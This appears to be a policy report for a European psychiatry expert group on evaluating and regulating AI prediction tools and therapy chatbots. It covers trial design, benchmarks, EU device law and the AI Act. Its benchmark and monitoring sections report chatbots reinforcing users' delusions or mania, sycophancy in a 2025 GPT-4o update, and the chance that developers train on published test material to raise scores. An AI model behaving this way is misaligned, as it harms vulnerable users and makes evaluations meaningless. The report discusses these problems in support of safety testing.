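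Coutts and colleagues treat an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.1 or less as good. Their model for long-standing schizophrenia had an ECE of 0.16 in its own sample and 0.23 among first-episode patients, whose chance of remission it underestimated. This is probably because only 30.5% of the long-standing patients were in remission after three months, compared with 67.8% of the first-episode patients. A hospital can often correct such an error by adjusting the predictions to its own remission rate, but only if it has recorded how its recent patients fared.

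### When an alarm is worth acting on

Even a well-calibrated model may be useless if the event is rare. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, 20 of whom (2%) will develop a disorder, using a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The test raises an alarm for 16 of the 20 people who will become ill, but also for 196 of the 980 who won't. Only 16 of the 212 alarms, or about 7.5%, are right. In the earlier relapse example, with the same sensitivity and specificity, 31% of alarms were right because 10% of those patients relapsed.

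Whether 7.5% is good enough depends on what the clinic does after an alarm. *Net benefit* takes this into account through an action threshold $p$, the lowest risk at which a doctor would want to act:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$TP$ is the number of true alarms, $FP$ the number of false ones and $n$ the number of people tested. Each false alarm has a weight of $p/(1-p)$. A doctor who would act at a risk of 5% accepts up to 19 unnecessary interventions for each necessary one, so a false alarm counts 1/19 as much as a true one. At 10%, the doctor accepts up to nine, so a false alarm counts 1/9 as much.

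At the 5% threshold, the test's net benefit is 0.016 − 0.196 × 1/19 = 0.0057, which is equivalent to finding 5.7 future patients per 1,000 people with no false alarms. At 10%, the net benefit is 0.016 − 0.196 × 1/9 = −0.0058, which is worse than treating no one.

| Net benefit per 1,000 people | Threshold of 5% | Threshold of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 |
| Treat people with an alarm | 5.7 | −5.8 |
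| Treat everyone | −31.6 | −88.9 |

This test is better than both treating everyone and treating no one only when the risk threshold for treatment is between about 0.5% and 7.5%. An extra phone call does little harm, so a clinic might offer it at a risk of 5% or less, and the test is worth using for that purpose. Few doctors would prescribe an antipsychotic at a risk of 10%, so using the test to make that decision would be harmful.

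Coutts and colleagues also calculated net benefit. Their model for long-standing schizophrenia was useful at thresholds between 50% and 90%, and their first-episode model only between 30% and 40%. They suggest doctors might start clozapine earlier in patients unlikely to respond to other drugs. Because clozapine can have dangerous side effects, a high threshold would be appropriate. In its planned framework, the expert group could ask developers to name the action that should follow an alarm and a sensible threshold for it, since without these nobody can tell from an AUC whether a tool is worth buying.

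### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the tool runs on data from current patients, but clinicians don't see its predictions. Researchers store the predictions and later compare them with what happened. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a model predicted at admission how long each child would stay in hospital. It ran silently for six months and covered 1,052 admissions.

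A silent trial catches problems that don't appear in an old dataset, where every record is complete. In a working clinic, a blood result may arrive two days after the decision, or a software update may change the name of a field. The trial would also show that the Dresden study relied on hindsight, because no discharge summary exists on the day a patient arrives.

Silent trials pose a special difficulty in psychiatry. If a silent tool flags a patient as likely to attempt suicide and the patient does so a week later, the family may reasonably ask why nobody looked at the alarm. But if staff act on the alarms, the trial is no longer silent and its results are harder to interpret. Researchers need to decide beforehand whether any alarm is serious enough to pass on. If the tool's accuracy is low, most alarms will be false. That is a good reason to keep them hidden, but an ethics committee should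 consider it before the trial starts.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* reports that there are no formal guidelines for these trials in health care. It found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025, which varied widely even in their name for the method. A short psychiatric protocol from the group would be useful. It could specify how long to run a tool, which missing data to record and what to do about alarms for suicide risk.

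### Randomised trials of patient outcomes

A silent trial can't show what clinicians will do with a prediction. They may ignore it, trust it too much or have no free appointment to offer. *AI as an intervention* argues that researchers should treat an AI tool like any other intervention and judge it by whether patients do better. This requires a randomised trial that compares care with and without the tool.

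A few trials in psychiatry come close to testing whether a prediction tool works. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, a statistical model identified patients at high risk of a suicide attempt, and researchers randomly assigned 561 participants to one of two kinds of alert. A pop-up that interrupted the clinician led to significantly more in-person risk assessments than an alert that didn't interrupt. Verhees and colleagues write that they know of no psychiatric prediction model tested prospectively, and this trial is a partial exception. However, both groups used the model, so the trial compared two ways of presenting its alerts and can't show whether the alerts prevented any suicide attempts.

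*Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes a more ambitious test in three large health systems, with fatal and non-fatal suicide attempts as the main outcome. In a stepped-wedge trial, all clinics eventually get the tool, but each starts at a randomly assigned time. Researchers compare clinics that already have it with those still waiting. This design suits health systems that want to introduce a tool everywhere but can't do so at once. However, the effects of other changes over time, such as a new helpline, can be mistaken for effects of the tool unless the analysis allows for them.

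Such trials have to be very large. To detect a fall in suicide attempts from 2% to 1.5% by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 10,800 patients in each group, and more if they randomised whole clinics. The expert group could recommend which intermediate outcomes, such as a completed safety plan, are worth measuring when a full trial isn't feasible.

### Unequal performance between groups of patients

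A tool can perform well on average but poorly for some patients, so researchers calculate accuracy and calibration separately by sex, age, ethnicity and treatment. Coutts and colleagues, who did this unusually thoroughly, found that balanced accuracy for remission in long-standing schizophrenia was 71.0% for men and 63.3% for women, who made up just over a quarter of the sample. In the first-episode model, it ranged from 53.5% among patients on quetiapine to 75.0% among those on haloperidol.

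These differences are less certain than they appear. The researchers report a probability of about three in a million that the gap between men and women arose by chance, but they calculated it from 100 overlapping divisions of the same patients, which makes chance look much less likely than it is. With 434 men and 160 women, the gap of 7.7 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly nine or ten points. The model may well be worse for women, but a larger sample would have to confirm it. The first-episode data were too limited to test ethnic groups separately, since almost 96% of the 323 participants were white, leaving about 14 others.

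Equal accuracy can also mean different things. Suppose the test from the base-rate example has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80% in two groups, one in which 2% of people will become ill and one in which 10% will. The test misses the same share of future patients in both groups, but an alarm is right 7.5% of the time in the first and 31% of the time in the second. Many more people in the low-risk group therefore get an unnecessary intervention for each person the test helps. No threshold can make an imperfect test equal in every respect when the groups' risks differ. A framework that requires "fairness" without specifying a measure would let developers choose whichever one makes their tool look best.

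The recorded outcome may be biased too. Coutts and colleagues point out that doctors misdiagnose schizophrenia more often in non-white patients. A model that reproduces those diagnoses perfectly will score well and repeat the doctors' mistakes.

Researchers can change only the age, gender or ethnicity in a written case and see whether a language model's answer changes. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab tested 14 models on psychiatric decisions, and every model's accuracy varied with patients' demographic details. Those were older models, but the test is easy enough to repeat with each new one.

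### How a chatbot benchmark works

Developers usually test chatbots with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. For mental health, building one involves four steps:

1. *Choosing the conversations.* Real chats are private, so clinicians write imitations or an LLM generates them.
2. *Setting the criteria.* Clinicians decide what a good reply should contain, such as a question about whether the user has a plan for suicide, and what it must avoid.
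3. *Collecting replies.* The chatbot either answers a prepared message or talks for many turns with a simulated patient, usually another LLM that follows a description of a person.
4. *Grading.* Clinicians or an LLM compare the replies with the criteria. If an LLM does the grading, researchers should check a sample against human judgements.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open benchmark of this kind, developed with more than 80 licensed experts. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, it has 1,215 synthetic conversations, and two specialists independently wrote criteria for each one before a third reviewed the criteria. OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol grades the responses, so other teams should check the scores.

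Clinicians are more credible graders than LLMs, but they are slower. USC Viterbi's *Can ChatGPT Be Your Therapist?* describes a study in which 100 mental health professionals graded answers to questions patients had posted on a public forum. An LLM can grade thousands of conversations in a day, but it may give higher grades to replies written in its own style. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reduces this risk by using LLMs from several companies as graders.

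An average score can hide gaps in what a benchmark covers. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) examined HealthBench, OpenAI's general medical benchmark, and identified 332 conversations about mental health. More than a quarter concerned postpartum depression. Only about 15 (4.5%) concerned a suicidal crisis, and about three (0.9%) concerned psychosis. A chatbot could fail every conversation about psychosis without any visible effect on its score.

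### Why single replies predict long conversations poorly

Single-reply tests can understate the risk of a long conversation because the chance of at least one harmful reply grows with the number of replies. If a chatbot gave a harmful reply 1% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would score 99% on a single-reply test but have a 63% chance of giving at least one harmful reply in 100. In practice the mistakes aren't independent, because a chatbot that has agreed with a delusion once is more likely to agree again.

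People also reveal a crisis gradually. Someone with an eating disorder may ask about a diet, then about exercise, then about how to avoid a family dinner, and each question looks harmless alone. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the company mpathic, for which 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. The six models handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that all models did worse on eating disorders and that, in tests on misinformation, they could amplify flawed reasoning over several turns. mpathic works for AI developers and sells its expertise in such tests, so these results need independent confirmation. They are consistent, however, with the increase in delusional content that Moore and colleagues saw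 in longer conversations.

In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published the largest test so far. Transluce simulated 157 users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania and had them hold more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of AI models. LLM judges looked for 14 kinds of behaviour that Transluce had defined with over 30 clinical experts. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. That is a large improvement, but the new models vary so much that a hospital would need the result for the particular version it plans to use.

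Most testers reach a model through the interface for software developers, while the public uses an app with its own instructions and safeguards. Transluce got special access to compare the two. Apart from showing banners with sources of help, the apps were not generally safer than the developer interface. Transluce couldn't make this comparison for GPT-4o because OpenAI had already removed the model from its app.

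An LLM simulating a suicidal teenager may describe feelings more clearly than a real teenager would, and the simulation doesn't capture someone returning every night for three months. Transluce used anonymised information about real chats from OpenAI and Anthropic to make its simulated users more realistic. It has also published the transcripts, user descriptions and scoring rules, so other researchers can check them for mistakes. But developers can also train their chatbots on this material and raise their scores without improving much else. A European benchmark could avoid this by publishing its method and some examples while keeping most test conversations secret.

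Even a good benchmark measures only what a chatbot writes. Researchers still need a trial to learn whether people feel better or worse after using the chatbot.

### Reporting standards

Researchers already have several checklists for publishing such tests. *Hematoma expansion in intracerebral hemorrhage* explains that TRIPOD+AI lists what a paper about a prediction model should report, and that PROBAST+AI helps readers judge its risk of bias. DECIDE-AI covers early studies with clinicians, SPIRIT-AI covers the protocols of randomised trials, and CONSORT-AI covers their results.

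The group has little need for another checklist. Coutts and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI, which makes their paper easier to criticise because it reports the figures on calibration, drugs and sex. But a checklist can't make a weak model useful, and it leaves many choices open. Hieronymus and colleagues note that the original version of PROBAST didn't address the problem of judging a model with many predictors on the data used to build it. A general checklist also doesn't specify which definition of remission to use, although in the study by Coutts and colleagues the choice of outcome determined whether a model transferred. Psychiatric studies would be much easier to compare if researchers agreed on a few standard outcomes for each disorder.

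### The ECNP recommendations for mental health apps

ECNP's digital health network, which dates from 2021, has already agreed on how to evaluate mental health apps. The *Recommendations of the ECNP Digital Network*, published online in June 2026, state that an evaluation should at least measure whether the app works, whether people can use it and find it acceptable, how satisfied they are, and whether it causes adverse effects. Evaluators should also report data breaches, and developers should design apps together with the people who will use them.

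The network pays particular attention to dropout. If 1,000 people download an app but only 100 still use it after two months, and 60 of those feel better, the developer could advertise a success rate of 60%, although the rate among everyone who downloaded it might be as low as 6%. The network therefore recommends that evaluators examine how people use an app, when they stop and why.

The experts reached these recommendations with the Delphi method, which replaces open discussion with repeated voting. In a typical Delphi study, the organisers draw up a list of proposals, and each expert rates them without knowing how the others voted. The organisers then send round a summary of the ratings and comments, and the experts vote again, changing their ratings if they wish. This repeats until enough experts agree on a proposal or the organisers drop it. A well-known professor therefore has less influence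 than in a meeting. *Evaluation Criteria for Weight Management Apps* gives this and the ease of consulting experts in different places as reasons for using the method.

In that study, 107 of 114 proposed criteria reached the organisers' threshold for agreement. Experts easily agree that an app should be safe, effective, private and simple to use, but they find it harder to say which requirement matters most when an app can't meet them all. The organisers needed a further statistical step to reduce the list to 53 crucial criteria. Agreement also doesn't show that the experts are right. If they all wrongly believe that satisfied users get better, another round of voting won't reveal the mistake.

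The group could adopt most of the app recommendations for therapy chatbots, though this would take deliberate effort because none of the 19 authors is a member. Frequent updates are harder to handle. Suppose a therapy app does well in a trial that ends in March, and in June the developer replaces the LLM behind it. The name and screens stay the same, but the replies come from a system that nobody has tested on patients. A new trial could take a year, by which time the developer may have changed the model again. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes conventional randomised trials as a poor fit for software that keeps changing, and recommends more flexible trials combined with continuous monitoring.

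Experts can vote on a rule for updates, such as running the same secret test conversations on every new version and requiring a new trial if the results differ by more than an agreed margin. The rule would protect patients only if chatbots with better scores also produced better outcomes, which a vote can't establish. Researchers could find out by running one common benchmark on every chatbot that goes through a trial and comparing the scores with patient outcomes.

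## Regulation and monitoring after release

A therapy chatbot that changes after its trial is a problem for regulators as well as researchers. The group's fifth goal, governance, covers such problems. European law already addresses many of them, but how strictly it does so depends mainly on what the maker says a tool is for. Two chatbots that give a depressed user the same reply can therefore fall under very different rules.

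### What makes software a medical device

Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating a disease. Regulators look for this intention in the label, instructions and advertising. For example, a module that analyses hospital notes and suggests a dose is a medical device, but a record system that only stores the notes is not.

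In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that equipment for investigating a bodily process is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The case concerned BioSemi, which sold equipment for recording brain activity and said that it wasn't for medical use. A competitor, Brain Products, argued that it was a medical device anyway.

Devices fall into four classes of increasing risk: I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers of ordinary class I devices certify the products themselves. In the higher classes, the maker needs a certificate from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess devices. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which consists of representatives of the member states, publishes non-binding guidance on classifying software. The current version dates from June 2025, according to the European Commission's *Update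 MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025). A draft from the month before, available from the trade association Pharma Deutschland, sorts software by how serious the patient's situation is and how much depends on the output:

| Patient's situation | Software diagnoses or treats | Software drives clinical decisions | Software only informs decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
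| Other | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The class also determines whether an AI device is "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. Devices in class IIa or above are high-risk, but ordinary class I devices are not, according to a table from official guidance that Hogan Lovells reproduces. Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their training data for bias, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logs. They will also have to explain the system's limits to users and enable human oversight. The same notified body can check compliance with both laws, according to MDCG (2025).

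### A relapse predictor in a hospital

Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that estimates each patient's risk of relapse from their records. The MDR's definition of a medical device explicitly includes prediction, so the program qualifies. The draft guidance treats depression as a serious condition and assigns class IIb to software that scores depression for diagnosis. A relapse estimate that helps staff decide whom to call drives a decision without making a diagnosis, so class IIa seems right. If the program estimated suicide risk instead, a regulator could reasonably call the situation critical and require class IIb.

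In either class, a notified body has to assess the program before the company can sell it. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the hospital will have to follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the program and keep its logs for at least six months.

The MDR lets hospitals and other health institutions build predictors for their own use without going through a notified body, under certain conditions. One condition is that no equivalent product on the market would meet their patients' needs. Another is that they can't pass the device on to another legal entity. A university hospital in Münster could use its own program on its wards, but it would need certification before giving the program to Dresden. This limit matters for the group because most of its members work in academic institutions and want tools that function across Europe.

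### A therapy chatbot sold as treatment

A chatbot that its maker advertises as a treatment for depression is also a medical device, but its class depends on how it works. The draft guidance puts cognitive therapy software in class III if it makes a diagnosis and itself adapts the therapy based on the result. If a specialist uses the software's results to choose the therapy, the software falls in class IIa.

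A chatbot built on an LLM could easily end up in class III, because it may infer from a message that the user has got worse and change its approach. Class III includes artificial heart valves, and makers normally have to run a clinical investigation for devices in this class. The maker of a fixed self-help course might argue that it belongs in class I because it offers exercises and doesn't inform any treatment decision. If the regulator agreed, the course would need no notified body and would not be high-risk under the AI Act.

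National device authorities supervise the chatbot once it is on sale. They do so even if the company also trained the underlying language model, because the AI Act leaves medical devices to them.

These rules give a maker two ways to reduce its obligations. It can leave treatment decisions to a clinician, which is probably also safer for patients. Or it can drop all medical claims and sell the same chatbot as a "wellness companion". The maker then loses some credibility but avoids the certificate and possibly a trial, so it isn't surprising that so few mental-health chatbots on sale have been through a trial.

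### A general-purpose chatbot used for comfort

OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a treatment, so under the reasoning in the BioSemi case it is not a medical device, no matter how many people confide in it. It therefore has no risk class, and no notified body examines it.

It is less clear whether a safety feature could change this. Gooding and colleagues list Facebook's software for detecting users who express suicidal intent among AI applications for monitoring patients, although Facebook isn't a health service. ChatGPT's developers train it to recognise a crisis and respond well. They can call this a precaution, and regulators will probably accept that. But if detecting suicidal thoughts counted as a medical purpose, a company could avoid the device rules by making its chatbot worse at detecting them.

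The AI Act applies to ChatGPT. A chatbot must make clear that it is an AI, and it must not manipulate people or exploit weaknesses due to age or disability in ways that cause significant harm. Companies with the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. These rules don't make an ordinary chatbot high-risk. A version that inferred sadness from a user's voice or face could be high-risk, because the Act lists emotion recognition from biometric data as a high-risk use. Inferring sadness from typed messages doesn't count, since text isn't biometric data.

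Which authority supervises an AI system depends on who made its underlying model. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission's AI Office is solely responsible for supervising a system when the same company, or group of companies, develops both the system and its general-purpose model. ChatGPT is one such system. A national authority would normally supervise a small company's companion app that runs on OpenAI's model, even if users had the same kinds of conversation with it as with ChatGPT.

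### Has Europe left a gap?

Burns (2025), in *Europe’s Regulatory Failure on Generative AI and Mental Health*, argued that Europe has failed to regulate generative AI in mental health. Some chatbots may count as medical devices, but many others appear to be outside existing law, and nobody in Europe systematically records which products people use or what harm they do. He criticised the AI Office for involving few medical experts. He also criticised the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, for relying on technology companies and even children to identify harm.

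Burns wants precautionary action. He cites EU reports that examined 88 cases in which critics had called a regulation an overreaction and found only four where the criticism was justified. This is a good reason not to wait for certainty, but it doesn't show which rule for chatbots would work. A strict rule might also lead companies to block all emotional conversations, including those that help people.

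The reply to Burns is that several other laws already apply to these products. Data protection law is the best example. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion chatbot Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. In 2025, it fined the developer EUR 5 million. Consumer law also prohibits false claims that a product can cure an illness, and the AI Act prohibits harmful manipulation.

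The reply is correct, but these laws deal with data, advertising and deception. None of them requires a company to show before release that long conversations with its chatbot are safe for someone who is depressed or becoming psychotic. Medical device law would require such evidence, but it is written for products with a defined medical purpose, which a general-purpose chatbot doesn't have. It might be better to separately require companies whose chatbots have very many users to test them for psychiatric harm and publish the results. The group would be well placed to propose the tests, though it would first have to decide that general-purpose chatbots are part of its job.

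### When the rules apply

The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It delayed the duties for medical devices by one year, to August 2028. Duties for uses that the Act lists separately, such as emotion recognition, apply from December 2027.

| Date | What applies or is due |
|---|---|
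| 2 February 2025 | Bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI |
| 2 August 2027 | Commission must specify which AI Act duties it will limit because device law or other product law already gives equal protection |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for separately listed uses |
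| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A device already on the market by the 2028 date has to meet the new duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore avoid them by releasing a therapy chatbot in July 2028 and not significantly changing its design. That would keep the tested version in use, but the exemption might also discourage the company from replacing an old language model with a safer one.

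The duties themselves may change before 2028. During the negotiations on the Omnibus, the European Parliament wanted to move AI requirements for devices into device law. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that devices would then keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful high-risk obligations. According to the industry association MedTech Europe, the member states insisted on applying both laws in parallel and prevailed. The association sees the revision of device law as the next opportunity to move the requirements.

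The Commission proposed that revision in December 2025, and it has not yet become law. It would largely remove medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains. The Commission could still add specific AI rules later. The proposal would also put some software in lower risk classes and replace five-year certificates with continuous, risk-based reviews, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026).

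On 3 December 2026, the Parliament's public health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. The committee supports removing duplicate requirements and wants the Commission to write rules tailored to AI devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The full Parliament is due to vote between 14 and 17 December, followed by negotiations with the member states. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) describes smaller changes that are further along, including new rules on notified bodies' quotations and deadlines, which will cover contracts signed from 25 February 2027.

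If the group finishes its framework in 2027, it will have to describe AI duties that the Commission and Parliament are still rewriting. It could avoid this problem by concentrating on clinical questions that will need an answer under either version of the law, such as what counts as harm from a therapy chatbot.

### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), where group member Francesca Edelmann works, regulates medical devices in the UK. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to products sold only in Great Britain, and the UK has no equivalent law. British device rules still follow older EU directives, which often put software in a lower risk class than the MDR does. Great Britain currently also accepts devices with the EU's CE mark, and Northern Ireland applies the MDR.

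The MHRA has published more specific guidance on mental health software than the EU has. The MHRA's *Digital mental health technology* (2025) classes software as a medical device if it has a medical purpose and complex functionality. The full guidance counts both predicting relapse and acting as an "AI therapist" as clinical tasks.

It also explains how to recognise a medical purpose that the maker hasn't stated. An app for "low mood" has a medical purpose if its materials imply that people with diagnosable symptoms could use it. One clue is that the app includes the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and lets people continue whatever their score. Another is that a National Health Service (NHS) provider recommends the app. An app that tracks an athlete's mental performance and doesn't suggest any medical benefit has no medical purpose.

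The guidance makes it harder to escape regulation by calling a therapy chatbot a wellness product. It also suggests checking how people use a product, which could in principle matter for ChatGPT, since many people talk to it about suicidal thoughts. But the starting point is still the maker's intended purpose, and classifying a general-purpose chatbot as a medical device because of how people use it would be a large step for the MHRA.

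### Getting a health app paid for in Germany

Approval allows a maker to sell a device, but it doesn't oblige anyone to pay for it. Germany has had a national payment route for health apps since 2020. Doctors and psychotherapists can prescribe any app in an official directory, and the patient's statutory health insurer pays. Patients with a suitable diagnosis can also ask their insurer directly. It works as follows:

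1. The maker gets the app certified as a medical device in class I, IIa or IIb.
2. It applies to the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM), which normally decides within three months. BfArM checks data protection, security and evidence that the app improves patients' health or care.
3. If the evidence for a class I or IIa app is promising but incomplete, BfArM can list it provisionally, usually for a year, while the maker runs a study.
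4. The maker sets the price at first, within limits, and later negotiates it with the insurers.

Class IIb apps must show a medical benefit to enter the directory, and class III apps can't enter it. A chatbot that adapts treatment to its own diagnosis would therefore face the strictest approval process and still be ineligible for this payment route. This gives makers another reason to keep a clinician involved or to argue for a lower class.

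Other countries have their own procedures. The session *Digital mental health in Europe*, at the European Health Forum Gastein in October 2026, drew on a study comparing how European countries approve and pay for mental health apps. The group could use that study in its planned map of regulation.

### Monitoring a relapse predictor step by step

Drift is a change in a tool's performance after release because patients, clinical practice or the software has changed. To detect it, a hospital needs a record of normal performance. Suppose it introduces the relapse predictor from the earlier example, which flags 26% of patients. A monitoring plan could look like this:

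1. *Record the starting point.* During the silent trial, the hospital notes the alarm rate, the predicted risks, the actual relapses and the share of missing data.
2. *Log every prediction.* Each entry has the date, the software version, the input data, the predicted risk, whether anyone saw the alarm, and what they did about it.
3. *Check the input.* A program looks for sudden changes, such as a questionnaire score that is missing for half the patients after a software update. This can reveal a fault within days.
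4. *Check the alarm rate.* With $n$ patients a month and a normal alarm rate $p$, a common rule is to investigate when the number of alarms falls outside

$$np \pm 3\sqrt{np(1-p)}$$

With 400 patients and an alarm rate of 26%, the expected number of alarms is 104. Fewer than 78 or more than 130 would be very unlikely by chance.

5. *Compare predictions with outcomes.* If the predicted risks of 400 patients add up to 40 relapses and 60 occur, the model probably underestimates risk. This is the most informative check, but for a one-year prediction the hospital has to wait a year.
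6. *Act on limits agreed in advance.* The hospital decides beforehand which result leads to an investigation, which one to switching the tool off, and how staff will work without it.

A case at the University of Michigan's hospital shows why the last step matters. In April 2020, the hospital switched off a widely used alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software hadn't changed, but the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients, and the alarm was going off too often without good reason.

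A useful predictor can also appear to have drifted. In the earlier example, 80 of 260 flagged patients relapsed, or 31%. If staff acted on the alarms and prevented half of these relapses, only 40 patients would relapse, or 15%, and the alarms would seem to be right half as often. If the developer then retrained the model on these records, the model would learn that such patients were at low risk and might stop flagging them. The log therefore has to include what staff did, though it can still be hard to tell who would have relapsed without help.

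The hospital should also run these checks separately for different groups of patients, which may require data on ethnicity. The Omnibus allows both developers and users of AI to process such sensitive data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. One condition is that nobody else may access the data. Hospitals relying on this rule therefore couldn't pool patients' ethnicity data in one database, but each could probably calculate its own error rates and share the totals.

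### Monitoring a chatbot

A chatbot can rarely be checked against a single outcome such as relapse. Its maker can log the model version, its written instructions, safety alerts and when staff stepped in. Reading a sample of conversations would reveal more, but these are very private, so users need to know who might read them.

Rerunning a fixed set of test conversations avoids the privacy problem, but the set has to be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance. If an old version fails 20 of 1,000 conversations and a new one fails 40, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference between 2 and 4 failures in 100 easily could be.

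Makers must also test for the right problems. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic, and began to withdraw it three days later. The update had done well in the company's usual tests, and users in a trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. A maker's monitoring plan for a therapy chatbot should include one, along with tests of how the chatbot responds to delusions and suicidal users in long conversations.

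### When an update needs a new approval

For a certified device, the notified body has to approve changes that could affect safety or performance. Replacing the language model behind a therapy chatbot almost certainly needs approval, but correcting a spelling mistake in a menu doesn't.

The AI Act will add a requirement for a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change in the system's purpose or a change that affects compliance and that the manufacturer didn't plan for in the original assessment. Bird & Bird's *Navigating the interplay of MDR and AIA* advises manufacturers to consider this concept carefully. If a system keeps learning after release, the manufacturer can describe the expected changes in advance and have them assessed once. For the relapse predictor, such a plan might allow yearly recalibration with local data, as long as sensitivity stays above 75%,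 but not the addition of phone data.

The Parliament's health committee wants to exempt some device updates from a full reassessment. This makes sense for security fixes and small corrections, which patients should get quickly. Judging an update by how much of the software changed would be risky for language models, because a short new instruction can alter every reply.

### Reporting harm

The maker of a medical device must report a serious incident to the national authority if the device may have contributed to it. Serious incidents include deaths and serious deteriorations in health, such as those that lead to hospital admission. The deadline is normally 15 days, or 10 after a death or an unexpected serious deterioration. The Commission's proposal would extend the 15-day deadline to 30 days for certain incidents.

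Psychiatric incidents are harder to recognise than a pump failure. Depression often worsens for reasons unrelated to a chatbot, and a predictor with 80% sensitivity will miss one relapse in five even when it works as intended. Makers also have to report significant increases in less serious incidents, which good monitoring data can help them detect. But a maker can report only what it hears about, so clinicians have to ask patients about their chatbots and pass on what they learn. The group could write a short list of events to report, such as a patient stopping medication on a chatbot's advice.

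Reporting duties are much weaker for general-purpose chatbots than for medical devices. The AI Act's ordinary reporting rules cover high-risk systems. Companies with the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but a psychiatrist who suspects that an ordinary chatbot worsened a patient's psychosis has no equivalent of the reporting system for medical devices.

### Who is responsible, and who can withdraw a tool

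If a patient is harmed, the maker, the hospital and the clinician may each be liable, and national courts decide who is. A clinician who follows obviously wrong advice can be negligent, and so can a hospital that ignores signs of drift. A hospital can also take on the maker's duties under the AI Act by giving a system a new, high-risk purpose, such as using a general-purpose chatbot to predict relapse.

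A new EU directive on product liability will make claims against makers easier. It applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software and medically recognised damage to psychological health. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was negligent. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Burns criticised the EU for abandoning a separate directive on AI liability, and the product directive fills only part of that gap. A family would still have to make a plausible case that a chatbot contributed to a suicide, which is difficult when the person was already ill.

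A hospital can stop using a tool immediately. The maker can recall it, the notified body can suspend its certificate, and the national authority can order it off the market. For ChatGPT and similar products, the AI Office can investigate, impose fines and order the product withdrawn. It can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day until it complies. If a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a chatbot, the office has up to four months to say whether it will act, which is a long time if the chatbot is encouraging people to harm themselves.

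Withdrawing a therapy chatbot can affect patients, particularly those who depend on it. Woebot closed its app in June 2025, and its founder largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting American regulators' requirements. A hospital that prescribes a chatbot should therefore know in advance how patients will get their records and who will take over their care if the product is withdrawn.

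## How the group's plan compares with other expert proposals

Several other bodies have already given advice on AI in mental health, none of it legally binding. They agree that hospitals need better evidence before they adopt a tool, that someone has to record any harm it does, and that patients should have a say in its design. They differ mainly on what to do first. This choice is important for the ECNP group because it has three years and very little money, and probably can't pursue all five of its goals.

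### Who has already made proposals

The proposal most like the group's own comes from Linardon, Firth and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary research priorities for artificial intelligence in mental health*, a position paper with 20 authors in *The Lancet Psychiatry*. It appeared online in July 2026, three months before the launch in Munich, and none of its authors belongs to the group. They describe fragmented research, inconsistent standards and a near absence of safeguards, and set priorities in four areas:

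- *Safety and evidence:* robust comparative trials, standard safety tests, and regulation that can adapt as the technology changes.
- *Ethics, equity and patients:* transparent reporting, representative datasets, and patients' views at every stage of a tool's life.
- *Clinicians:* the skills they need, who is accountable for decisions that involve AI, and trials of new ways to divide the work.
- *Implementation:* tools that work with hospitals' existing systems, and a lasting way to pay for them.

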